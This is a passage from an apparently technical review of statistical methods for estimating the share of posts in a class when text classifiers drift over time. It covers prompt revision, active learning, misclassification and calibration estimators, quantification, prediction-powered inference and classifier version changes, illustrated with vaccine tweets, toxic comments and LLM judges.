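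A classifier trained on labels from the later period scored 65.8, so the method closed slightly less than half of the gap. Changes in language may not explain all of the remaining gap. Liu and colleagues automatically converted the earlier notes' codes, which came from an older edition of the coding system. If the conversion changed which notes count as having a diagnosis, the method could not detect that from unlabelled text.

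### Revising a prompt

A team using a large language model can revise its written instructions instead of retraining it. The team can add a definition, a note on new slang, or a few recent posts with their correct labels. When the CDC changed its definition of influenza-like illness in 2021, a team could have added the new definition to a prompt in one sentence, while a trained classifier would have needed relabelled examples.

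Espinosa and Salathé wrote eight prompts for classifying tweets by vaccine stance. The simplest contained only the question, and a later one added the six example tweets that the crowd workers had seen. The researchers then ran each prompt on a random sample of 100 tweets and added some of the misclassified ones to the next prompt as examples, especially those the model had wrongly labelled neutral. The longest list had 19 examples and six exceptions. The last prompt also explained the difference between a tweet's general sentiment and its stance on vaccines.

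This procedure could be repeated every quarter with new mistakes, but Espinosa and Salathé did not test repeated updates because their tweets were a random sample of the whole period from 2019 to 2022. To test updating, researchers would revise the prompt on tweets from one year and compare the old and new versions on tweets from the next. No such test on health posts appears to have been published.

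The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses 12 dated datasets, including patents and biomedical papers, and finds that language models generalise better between neighbouring years than between distant ones. Recent test data may therefore predict a model's near-future performance better than older data, so a team choosing between two prompts should compare them on its newest labelled posts.

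Updates can also make a classifier worse. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests models on facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 and on facts that did not. It warns that a method can succeed on the changed facts while getting worse on the unchanged ones. Similarly, examples about COVID-19 boosters could make a prompt worse at classifying tweets about measles, so every revision should include a check on older posts. Even a successful revision changes how the trend is measured, which makes results from before and after it harder to compare.

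### Labelling the most informative posts

Active learning aims to get more from each label by using the classifier to select posts for annotation. It usually selects those with the least certain predictions, such as a tweet given a 51% probability of being hostile. Annotators label these posts, the team retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats. Müller and Salathé designed their platform Crowdbreaks to work this way in 2019, with a queue that favoured uncertain and recent tweets. They expected it to need far fewer labels than random sampling but left the balance between uncertainty and recency for later work.

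Labelling only the posts that the classifier is least certain about can miss errors caused by drift, because the classifier can be confidently wrong. For example, it may treat "isolated" in a tweet about quarantine as a clear sign of depression, and annotators may never see the mistake.

The posts chosen for labelling also give a biased estimate of the true share of hostile posts. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 tweets are hostile to vaccines. The classifier is unsure about 1,000 tweets, of which 500 are hostile, and confident about the other 9,000, of which 1,500 are hostile. The team labels 300 unsure tweets and 100 confident ones, drawn at random from each group. On average, it will find 150 hostile tweets among the unsure ones and about 17 among the confident ones. Hostile tweets would then make up about 42% of the labelled sample, more than twice the true 20%.

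Weighting each label by the post's chance of selection removes the bias:

estimated share = (1 / N) × Σ (labelᵢ / πᵢ).

The estimated share of hostile posts is the sum of labelᵢ / πᵢ over the labelled posts, divided by N, the number of posts in the stream. Here labelᵢ is 1 for a hostile post and 0 for any other, and πᵢ is the chance that the team selects post *i*. Because a post enters the sum with probability πᵢ, its average contribution is exactly labelᵢ. In the example, πᵢ is 0.3 for a tweet with an uncertain classification and 1/90 for one with a confident classification. The 150 hostile tweets in the uncertain group represent 500, the 17 in the confident group represent about 1,500, and the estimate is 20%.

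The correction makes the estimate less precise. Each chosen tweet that the classifier was confident about now represents 90 tweets, so a few chance differences among them have a large effect. The estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a simple random sample of the same size. The 400 chosen labels therefore estimate the true share only about as precisely as 140 random ones would.

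Weighting also requires that every post have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the classifier picks only the most uncertain posts, no weights can represent the others. In Crowdbreaks, a tweet's chance depended on the other tweets in the queue, which dropped older low-priority tweets when it was full, so weighting would have required recording those chances at the time. A simpler solution is to use part of the budget for a random sample for measurement and the rest for uncertain posts for training.

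### Better accuracy and a worse trend

Nearly all these experiments measure accuracy or F1 on the next batch of texts, not the balance between misses and false alarms on which a trend depends. D'Andrea and colleagues published percentages detailed enough to reconstruct the sensitivity and specificity for tweets against vaccination at each event. The last two columns of the table show the share of such tweets, calculated from these, that each classifier would have measured if the true share had been 20% throughout.

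| Event | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, retrained | Measured share, frozen | Measured share, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 62.1% | 62.1% | 26% | 26% |
| December 2016 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 14% | 15% |
| January 2017 | 61.9% | 68.3% | 18% | 21% |
| March 2017 | 64.7% | 71.8% | 19% | 20% |
| April 2017 | 63.0% | 63.0% | 18% | 24% |
| May 2017 | 61.6% | 60.0% | 22% | 26% |
| June 2017 | 62.1% | 59.1% | 28% | 37% |

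The true share was constant at 20%. The frozen classifier's accuracy barely changed, but the share it measured doubled between December and June. The retrained classifier was more accurate on average, but the share it measured rose more steeply and ended further from 20%.

With so few tweets per event, each measured share has a standard error of roughly three to six points, so chance may explain much of the movement. The real stream also had proportionally more neutral tweets than the hand-balanced samples, which would change the false-alarm rate. The table therefore cannot prove that retraining made the trend worse, but it shows that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better trend.

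The other experiments did not test how well the classifiers recovered a trend either. Röttger and Pierrehumbert gave each forum the same number of comments every month, so there was no trend to recover. Costa and colleagues set the true frequency of each hashtag in each window, so they could have compared it with the number of tweets that each scheme assigned to the hashtag, but they reported only F1.

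## Correcting the estimated share: theory and simulation

Researchers can correct the share a classifier reports without retraining it. They label a sample of posts by hand, measure the classifier's errors on it, and use them to adjust the count for the whole stream. When the labelled sample is old, the adjustment works only if some property of the errors has stayed the same since then, and that property differs between estimators.

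### Two corrections from the same labels

Suppose the vaccine researchers labelled a random sample of posts in the first year, when the true share of hostile posts was 20%. As before, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The same labels also give its predictive values: 80% of the flagged posts and 5% of the unflagged ones were hostile.

The misclassification estimator, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the first pair of numbers. It solves the measured-share identity for the true share:

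estimated share = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

It assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed, which is the case under pure label shift.

The calibration estimator uses the second pair:

estimated share = measured share × hostile proportion of flagged posts + (1 − measured share) × hostile proportion of unflagged posts.

It assumes that flagged posts are as likely to be hostile as before, and that the same is true of unflagged posts. Daughton and Paul's adjusted shares depend on the same assumption.

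If the true share rises from 20% to 28% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the raw measured share is 26%. The misclassification estimate is (0.26 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 28%, which is correct. The calibration estimate is 0.26 × 0.80 + 0.74 × 0.05, or 24.5%, which is further from the truth than the raw share. It is too low because it uses the old predictive values of 80% and 5%, which have risen with the true share to 86% and 7.6%. The raw share does well here partly because its errors happened to cancel at 20%.

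### The bias that more old labels cannot remove

In *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, Meertens and three co-authors proved that this happens in general. They considered a statistical office that labels one random test set, keeps the classifier, and publishes a new figure every month or quarter. Under label shift, the bias of the calibration estimator is

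bias = −(change in true share) × T / (m × (1 − m)),

where m is the measured share in the old test set and

T = old true share × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − old true share) × specificity × (1 − specificity).

The minus sign means that the bias is always in the opposite direction to the real change, so the estimator understates every rise and every fall. The bias does not depend on the size of the test set, apart from a remainder that quickly becomes negligible, so ten times as many labels from the first year would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

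In the vaccine example, T is 0.07 and m × (1 − m) is 0.16, so the estimator loses 44% of any real change, and the 8-point rise appears as 4.5 points. The change shrinks twice. The classifier first turns a real change of one point into a measured change of 0.75 points, as calculated earlier. Each one-point rise in the measured share then moves one point of posts from the group that is 5% hostile to the group that is 80% hostile, which adds 0.75 points to the estimate. Multiplying the two factors leaves 56% of the change.

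A second theorem shows that the bias is never larger than the change itself, so the estimator can miss a change completely but cannot reverse it. It also shows that if neither sensitivity nor specificity exceeds some value p (of at least one half), the estimator misses at least 4p(1 − p) of the change, which is 19% for p = 0.95 and 64% for p = 0.80. The estimator misses more of the change when the class is rare. If the old share is 2%, with sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.95, the formula gives a loss of 82%, so a doubling to 4% would appear as a rise to about 2.4%.

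Under label shift, the misclassification estimator has only a small bias, which shrinks as the test set grows, but its variance can be high. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), so a weak classifier magnifies chance errors in the measured error rates. Meertens and colleagues therefore compared the two estimators by mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. The calibration estimator had the lower error when the classifier was weak or the true share had hardly changed. It also had the lower error for some combinations of a rare class, a small test set and a weak classifier, however much the share had changed.

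In the vaccine example, with 500 labelled posts from the first year, their formulas give typical errors of about 1.8 points for the misclassification estimator and 3.7 for the calibration estimator after the rise to 28%. With only 50 labelled posts, the errors are about 5.8 and 5.4, so the biased calibration estimator is slightly better, but few surveillance teams have so few labels. The paper advises against using the calibration estimator on a time series unless there are new labels for every period.

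### Using scores instead of yes-or-no labels

Most classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, then label it yes or no by comparing the score with a threshold. This discards information, because with a threshold of 0.5, posts that score 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. If posts just above the threshold become more common, an estimator that uses only the labels cannot account for the change.

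Both corrections have versions that use the scores. The first starts from a calibration curve, the proportion of posts truly in the class at each value of the score. The probabilistic estimator looks up each new post's score on the old curve and averages the results:

estimated share = Σ (proportion of new posts with this score) × (old calibration curve at this score).

This is the calibration estimator with many groups of posts instead of two, and it assumes that the curve is stable.

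A mixture model assumes that the scores within each class have the same distribution as before. If s is the new true share, then

new distribution of scores = s × old distribution for hostile posts + (1 − s) × old distribution for other posts.

The program tries values of s from 0 to 1 and keeps the one whose mixture is closest to the observed scores, by some measure of distance between distributions. A related method, median sweep, estimates the share at every possible threshold and takes the median. With a single fixed threshold, a mixture model reduces to the misclassification estimator.

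In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) argue that which assumption is more plausible depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the label causes the text, as when a disease makes people describe symptoms, a change in the disease's prevalence should leave the score distribution within each class unchanged. If the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a comment is rude, the calibration curve is more likely to stay stable.

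For vaccine stance, the author's attitude shapes the tweet, which suggests a mixture model, but an annotator decides on the label by reading the tweet, which suggests a calibration curve. That curve can change even if the relation between texts and labels stays fixed. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.6 to jokes about vaccines, 10% of which are hostile, and to sarcastic complaints, 90% of which are. If the two are equally common, half the posts with that score are hostile. If complaints grow to 80% of those posts, 74% are hostile, although the same text would still get the same label.

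### A wrong assumption in simulation

Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data, where they knew the true share. Each of four scenarios had a base dataset and a target dataset of 20,000 items. In two scenarios they kept the score distribution within each class fixed and raised the true share from 20% to 60%. In the other two they kept the calibration curve fixed and changed how common each score was. Each pair included one scenario with a strong classifier, which separated the classes well, and one with a weak classifier.

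For the base dataset, they sampled up to 200 items from each tenth of the score range and fitted a smooth calibration curve to the items' true labels. They then estimated the share in the target dataset without using any of its labels.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share in base data | True share in target data | Mixture model | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
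| Scores within each class | Weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the right assumption, every estimate was within two points of the truth, even for the weak classifier. With the wrong one, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points and the weak classifier by 36 and 65. (The published settings for the second row would lead one to expect a calibration-curve estimate nearer 33% than 24%, which would still be far too low.)

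The mixture model's estimate reached 98% in the last row because the two classes had almost the same scores. The published settings imply average scores in the base data of about 0.42 for items in the class and 0.38 for the others. In the target data, the average over all items was 0.61. No mixture of the two base distributions has an average that high, so the closest fit consisted almost entirely of items in the class. A mixture model exaggerates like this whenever scores move for a reason other than a change in the share, because it can fit the movement only by changing the share.

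A calibration curve has the opposite effect, flattening the estimate as the theorem describes. For the same weak classifier, the curve ran only from about 27% at the lowest score to 38% at the highest, so the estimate had to stay within that range however the items changed. On a chart, the same stream could appear as a nearly level line with a calibration curve and a large wave with the other method.

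If no mixture of the old distributions resembles the new scores, the mixture model's assumption must be false. A good fit is weaker evidence that the assumption is true. Suppose the true share of hostile posts is 28%, and a quarter of them adopt new slang and get the same scores as ordinary posts. The new scores are still exactly a mixture of the two old distributions, so the model fits perfectly, but its estimate is 21%.

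### A year of toxic comments

Wu and Resnick also applied both methods to real comments on news stories, looking at toxic comments, which are rude or disrespectful and likely to drive others out of a discussion. These are not health data, but the task resembles a surveillance problem because it involves one old labelled sample, a commercial classifier and a weekly trend.

For 2022 they collected comments on 15,564 hard news stories that had at least ten comments on each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. For each story they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a controversial story had the same weight on all three. This gave about 4,300 to 5,600 comments per platform per day. The classifier was Google's Perspective, and the base dataset was comments from August 2021. Crowd workers labelled roughly 1,150 of those per platform, with five workers per comment and the majority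 deciding the label.

Perspective's scores were too high on all three platforms. Fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic by majority vote, though comments with that score were more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities therefore gave estimates that were far too high every week.

After the Perspective classifier changed in May 2022, Wu and Resnick noticed that it gave many comments a much lower score than before. They treated the two versions as separate classifiers, ran the new one on the August 2021 comments they had already labelled, and drew a second calibration curve. Because the new scores were lower, a given score now meant a higher chance of toxicity.

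The estimates from the calibration curves stayed almost level across the change, rising slightly on Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly on Twitter. The mixture model's estimates dropped sharply on all three platforms. This drop was probably an error, because toxicity is unlikely to have suddenly and lastingly fallen on all three in the same weeks. Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer the calibration curve for toxicity.

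The continuity is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that flattened every change, real or false, would also produce it. There were no human labels from 2022, so nobody knows whether either line was close to the truth. The test also involved a change in the classifier, so it cannot show how well either method would work when new slang changes the texts but the classifier stays the same.

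The mixture model and the calibration curve both gave YouTube the highest share of toxic comments, and the overall estimates were 12.9% for YouTube, 9.4% for Twitter and 7.8% for Reddit. But late in the year, the mixture model put Twitter below Reddit and the calibration curve put it above. The gap between the methods was much larger than the margins of sampling error, so a chart with only those margins would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

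Two checks can help researchers choose between the assumptions. They can run two unrelated classifiers on the same data and see which method gives similar shares for both. They can also label a second sample from a later date and see which property has stayed the same. The second check is more informative but needs new labels, which researchers can also use to estimate the current share directly.

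### Contests between estimators

In machine learning, estimating class shares is called quantification. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, compared 24 quantification methods on 40 datasets in more than five million runs. No method was best overall. With two classes, a group that included median sweep and DyS (a mixture model that sorts scores into bins) did best on average. Estimates were worse with three or more classes, which matters for a stance classifier with a neutral category.

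Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, use the example of an epidemic in which a virus is evolving resistance to an antibody treatment. Laboratories can test only a few samples, and a classifier predicts resistance in the rest from their genetic sequences. Their method, Precise Quantifier, is a Bayesian mixture model. It sorts the classifier's scores into eight bins with equal numbers of labelled cases and estimates the share and the two score distributions together, so the interval reflects the uncertainty in both.

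They compared it with 11 other methods on simulated data, on two sets of HIV sequences labelled by resistance to an antibody, and on six other datasets, including product and film reviews. It generally gave the narrowest 90% intervals that contained the true share about 90% of the time. It had an advantage when the classifier was fairly strong (an AUC of at least 0.86) and the labelled set was at least about half the size of the unlabelled one. A surveillance stream has a far smaller ratio, with perhaps a thousand labels for millions of posts. For small ratios, the best of the other methods was an older one that repeatedly updates the class shares and the classifier's probabilities until they agree.

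The two comparisons reached different results on the value of a better classifier. Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning the classifier made little difference with two classes, while Igiraneza and colleagues found that errors and intervals shrank steadily as the classifier improved. The results may differ because the improvements differed in size. Tuning usually adds little accuracy, but the simulated classifiers ranged in AUC from 0.64 to 0.96. Wu and Resnick's simulations also support using a strong classifier, but because it limits the damage from a wrong assumption.

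These contests all assume label shift. In the second, the researchers drew test sets with every share from 0% to 100% from the same pool of texts, so the texts within each class could not change. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) also simulated other kinds of drift in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Many methods that were robust to label shift were not robust to the other kinds, and none was robust to every kind they tested.

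A theoretical result suggests that a better algorithm will not solve this problem. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect solution to any one of three problems would solve the other two: estimating a class share in new data, estimating a classifier's accuracy on that data, and converting the classifier's scores into correct probabilities. An estimator that recovered the share without labels under every kind of drift would therefore also reveal the classifier's new accuracy without labels, which the earlier argument about real drift rules out.

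### When sensitivity falls

In the vaccine example, suppose again that the true share rises from 20% to 28%, but new slang lowers sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60. The classifier now flags 20.4% of posts. The table compares the resulting estimates with those for a classifier whose error rates stayed the same.

| Estimator | Property assumed stable | Errors unchanged | Sensitivity down to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
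| Raw count | – | 26.0% | 20.4% |
| Misclassification estimator | Sensitivity and specificity | 28.0% | 20.5% |
| Calibration estimator | Hostile proportions of flagged and unflagged posts | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Fresh audit sample | None | 28.0% | 28.0% |

The first three agree with one another within 0.2 points, and all are wrong by almost 8.

For a rare class, correcting with old error rates can distort the trend much more than making no correction. In the earlier example with a constant true share of 2%, a small loss of specificity raised the measured share from 6.5% to 8.5%. With the old error rates, the misclassification estimator would show a false rise from 2% to 4.6%.

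*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) gives a more extreme case. If 0.1% of items violate a platform's rules and a language model finds 90% of them, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes the measured share 90% too high. The misclassification estimator removes this bias exactly when the error rates are known, but a team would have to label many thousands of items to measure a rate of 0.1% with any precision.

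### A fresh audit and prediction-powered inference

The last row of the table comes from an audit sample, a random sample of current posts that people label. The simplest estimate is the hostile share among those labels, and the classifier plays no part in it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the audit with the classifier's output for the whole stream. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a general method for means, quantiles and regression coefficients that makes no assumption about the machine-learning model. For a share it has the same form as the risk estimate of Zhang and colleagues:

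estimated share = classifier's share in the whole stream + (human share in the audit − classifier's share in the audit).

The bracket measures the classifier's current average error. Suppose the team audits 500 random posts from the month in which the true share is 28% and sensitivity is 0.60. On average, 140 of them are hostile. The classifier finds 84 of these and wrongly flags 18 others, so it flags 102 in total. That is 38 too few, or 7.6 percentage points. Adding 7.6 to the measured share of 20.4% gives 28%.

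This correction works for any kind of drift, because the audit posts come from the same stream as the posts they correct. A worse classifier widens the interval but does not bias the estimate. With 500 audit posts, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points using the human labels alone and about 3.3 points using PPI, provided that the stream is large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible. With only 10,000 posts in the month, the PPI margin would be 3.4 points. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.80, the PPI margin would have been 2.7 points instead of 3.3.

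For a trend, the change between periods matters more than any one share. With 500 audited posts in each of the two months, PPI would estimate the 8-point rise to within about 4.1 points, and human labels alone would estimate it to within about 5.3. Either method would detect the rise in hostility, while the three estimators that rely on old labels would show no change.

The gain from PPI in this example is modest because the classifier's performance is modest. Without PPI, a team would need about 700 labels to estimate the share as precisely as it could with 500 labels and PPI. Merad and colleagues simulated a classifier whose output had a correlation of 0.9 with the human labels, and found that PPI with 500 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items was as precise as using about 1,100 labels alone.

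### Choosing an estimator for fresh labels

Plain PPI has a flaw that matters for rare classes. If the classifier is poor, its interval can be wider than the one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ:

estimated share = human share in the audit + λ × (classifier's share in the whole stream − classifier's share in the audit).

With λ = 0 the classifier has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. The program uses the λ that gives the narrowest interval.

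*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each estimator. The next table applies its formulas to 500 audited posts from a very large stream. The first column is the vaccine example after the loss of sensitivity. The second has a true share of 2%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and its margins are rough because only about ten of the 500 posts are in the class.

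| Method, with 500 fresh labels | Margin at a true share of 28% | Margin at a true share of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.9 points | ±1.2 points |
| PPI | ±3.3 points | ±2.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 points | ±1.1 points |
| Misclassification estimator, error rates from the audit | ±5.1 points | ±2.6 points |

For the rare class, plain PPI is clearly worse than using the labels alone, because the many false alarms add noise. PPI++ is slightly better than the labels alone. The misclassification estimator is the worst in both columns, even with up-to-date error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that its variance is higher than PPI's for any imperfect classifier that is better than chance. They also prove that no standard estimator beats a well-tuned PPI++ for yes-or-no labels when the samples are large.

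Their most precise estimator takes the proportions of hostile posts among flagged and among unflagged posts and averages them, weighted by how common each group is. This is the calibration estimator with proportions from the fresh audit. It is therefore among the best methods when labels are new, although it performs badly on a time series with old labels. This is why Meertens and colleagues make an exception for series with labels in every period.

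Chen, Lu and colleagues found that the theory held up on real data. They used three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. They kept the human choices for a random 10% of comparisons, estimated how often people preferred the first chatbot, and repeated this 1,000 times. In several cases the 90% interval from the language model's raw judgements never contained the true figure. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI. The misclassification estimator's intervals always contained it but spanned 76 to 96 points, which is too wide to be of much use. With only 40 to 50 labels, none of the intervals was narrow.

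For a rare class, changing which posts people label helps more than changing the formula. Wu and Resnick recommend using the classifier to choose the sample, with more labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. In the example with a true share of 2%, the best split of 500 labels is about 157 flagged posts and 343 unflagged ones, although only 6.5% of the stream is flagged. Weighting each group by its size in the stream then gives a margin of about ±0.8 points, which would take more than 1,200 labels with simple random sampling. The weights have to match the sampling, as in the earlier active-learning example. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* adds that checking a labeller on a convenience sample can give the wrong error rates, for instance if the most widely seen posts are also the hardest to label.

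### Reusing an audit

PPI's guarantee depends on the audit coming from the stream it corrects. If the vaccine team corrected every later month with its first-year audit, the bracket in the formula would always be zero, because misses and false alarms cancelled that year, and the corrected line would be identical to the raw one. Pournaki and Olbrich made a similar assumption when they used one set of 1,000 labels for 28 months of tweets.

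*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can fail badly. The study compares two language models on exam questions and uses a third to judge their answers. The two sets of answers are analogous to posts from two different months. On biology questions, the first model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the second's, but the judge was much worse at marking the first model's answers, with a Youden's J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for the second's.

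With one shared set of error rates, the misclassification estimator put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The raw judgements put it 13 points behind, so the correction more than doubled a gap that was already in the wrong direction. This happened because any mismatch between the old and current error rates enters the estimate, and dividing by J magnifies it when the classifier is weak. Fiedler also proves that PPI++ does not avoid this problem, because its only unbiased version with a shared set of labels is the misclassification estimator.

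The two models were almost equal on mathematics questions, and the difference in the judge's J between them could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put the first model 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Checking that error rates look stable is therefore a weak safeguard when the real change is small, as it often is from one month to the next.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction of the difference on biology right but overstated its size, at 13 to 15 points, and its intervals mostly missed the true value, which in theory should be rare. The estimates all depend on the same pool of labelled questions, so one unrepresentative draw may have affected them all. A health team that audits each month separately would avoid this risk, since chance errors in one month's audit do not carry over to the next.

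Even a valid correction can leave an estimate too uncertain to support a conclusion. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the misclassification estimator reduced the difference between two versions of a chatbot from 11 points to 3, whereas a more careful rating had put it at 7. When uncertainty in the error rates was included, the interval ran from −15 to +20 points. The researchers also had 288 other audited cases, but they did not use them for PPI because they had no evidence that the errors there matched those in the data they wanted to correct.

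## Replacing the classifier without breaking the series

The United States radically redesigned its National Health Interview Survey in 1997, and the redesign made childhood asthma appear to become less common. Van den Brakel and Roels (2010) cite this case in *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities*, a study from Statistics Netherlands, as an example of what can happen when nobody runs the old and new surveys side by side.

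If a team keeps an old text classifier, the classifier's errors change as the posts change. Statistical offices often accept this, according to *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, because labelling new data in every period costs too much. If the team switches to a new version, a step in the chart on that date may come from the new version, a change in public opinion or both. The two effects can also cancel, so a smooth line across the switch does not prove that the versions agree.

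Van den Brakel and Roels treat a survey figure as the true value plus a bias from the survey design, so a redesign shifts the series by the difference between the old and new biases. When one classifier version replaces another, that difference depends on the true share of positive texts and on how far each version has drifted, so a single correction rarely fits the whole series.

### Running both versions side by side

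Survey statisticians regard a parallel run of the old and new methods as the reliable way to deal with a break in a series, but it needs a large sample for each survey, which is often too expensive. A parallel run of two classifiers costs little because both versions can label the same posts.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language-model systems, proposes measuring, as a first check, the share of items on which two versions give different outputs. With yes-or-no labels, switching versions cannot change the share of posts labelled positive by more than this, so if the versions disagree on 1% of posts, the step in the series is at most one percentage point. A large disagreement is harder to interpret, because 10% of posts can change label without causing a step if half of them change in each direction.

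Offices that publish causes of death do a parallel run called bridge coding. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* describes how they code a large set of death certificates under both systems when the International Classification of Diseases changes or software replaces manual coding. They then divide the new count for each cause by the old count to get a comparability ratio, where 1.00 means no net effect. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2* also uses this ratio. Ratios differ between countries, so one country probably can't use another's, and a ratio estimated on Twitter data would be just as doubtful for Reddit.

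Applying such a ratio to a drifting classifier can erase a real change. Suppose the true share of hostile vaccine posts rises from 20% to 28% over two years, while new slang lowers the old version's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60. A new version, trained on third-year posts, has a sensitivity of 0.80 on those posts but only 0.65 on first-year ones, because its training data lack some of the older arguments. Both versions have a specificity of 0.95 throughout.

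| Series | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 20.0% | 28.0% | +8.0 |
| Old version throughout | 20.0% | 20.4% | +0.4 |
| Old version, then new version | 20.0% | 26.0% | +6.0 |
| Same, with old figures multiplied by the overlap ratio | 25.5% | 26.0% | +0.5 |
| New version applied to the whole archive | 17.0% | 26.0% | +9.0 |

Running both versions during an overlap in the third year gives a ratio of 26.0 / 20.4, or 1.27. This ratio is right for the overlap months, but it overcorrects the first year, when the old version had not yet lost sensitivity. Multiplying all the old figures by it therefore hides nearly all of the rise. Switching without adjustment comes closer to the true change, but almost all of the measured rise then appears in a single month, and an analyst might well dismiss it as an artefact.

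Human labels from both years can reveal any of this, but the overlap alone cannot, because it compares the versions only with each other. A team that has kept its posts can still draw a random sample from the first year and have people label it, whereas a survey office cannot interview the people of 1996 again.

If there was no overlap, analysts can try to estimate the step from the series itself. Van den Brakel and Roels did this for a Dutch survey that switched in 2005 from home interviews all year round to telephone interviews in autumn. They modelled the series as a trend plus a variable that is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and used the variable's coefficient to estimate the step. The estimate is trustworthy only if the true trend ran smoothly through the changeover. A smooth trend is least likely during an upheaval such as a pandemic, which is often why teams update a classifier.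 *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* compared similar estimates with bridge coding. For three groups of causes of death in Canada and three in Italy, the two methods disagreed on whether the new coding had raised or lowered the count. In all six groups the ratio of the new count to the old was close to 1, so the time-series method is least reliable for small steps.

### Rescoring the archive

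A team can also run the new version on every stored post and publish the result as a single series. This removes the step at the switch, but the error rate still changes over time, as the last row of the table shows. The new version misses a larger share of hostile posts from the first year than of later ones, so the early part of the series is too low and the rise is too steep.

Before rescoring, a team can check how well its method works on texts older than its training data. *Building for Tomorrow* (2022) sets out a procedure that trains a classifier on each year, tests it on texts from other years, and averages macro-F1 for each gap in time. For a trend, the team would instead record sensitivity and specificity, and look at the cases where the test year comes before the training year. Training on labels from the whole period should reduce the bias if the old labels are still right. A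 large language model adds another risk, because its pretraining text may describe events that happened after the posts were written.

The computing cost of rescoring old posts depends on the model. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li puts a call with about 600 input tokens and 30 output tokens at $0.00156 for a strong language model and $0.000195 for a cheap one. At those prices, rescoring Müller and Salathé's 57.5 million tweets would cost about $90,000 with the strong model or $11,000 with the cheap one. Leaving out the retweets would cut the larger figure to about $28,000. For small classifiers that run on a team's own machines, posts that are no longer available are a bigger obstacle than computing cost.

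### A fixed set of labelled posts

A third remedy is to keep one set of labelled posts out of all training and run every version of the classifier on it. Because the posts never change, any change in the results must come from the classifier.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli tested how changing model versions affects grades, using 977 Portuguese practice essays that 12 language models graded from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and the average grade differed within every pair, by 19 to 133 points. Grades rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 with Sonnet 4.6. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have seen a steep false decline. Adjusting each version to human grades on 100 essays removed this decline on average and left an error of up to 13 points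 in 95% of cases. Regrading the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

Yes-or-no labels carry less information than graded scores. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 with 80% power, a team needs about 40 truly hostile posts if both versions label the same posts and the new one finds none that the old one missed. A team that compares different posts from two periods needs 80 hostile posts from each. If 2% of posts are hostile, a random set of 200 would contain only about four of them, so the fixed set has to include extra hostile posts.

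The average change can also differ between the fixed set and the stream. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer of two Gemma versions was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially built test set but by only 0.11 on a broader pool. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the change was instead larger on the pool, at 0.73 compared with 0.45 on the test set. The newer Gemma was also stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the right correction depended on the mix of weak and strong proposals.

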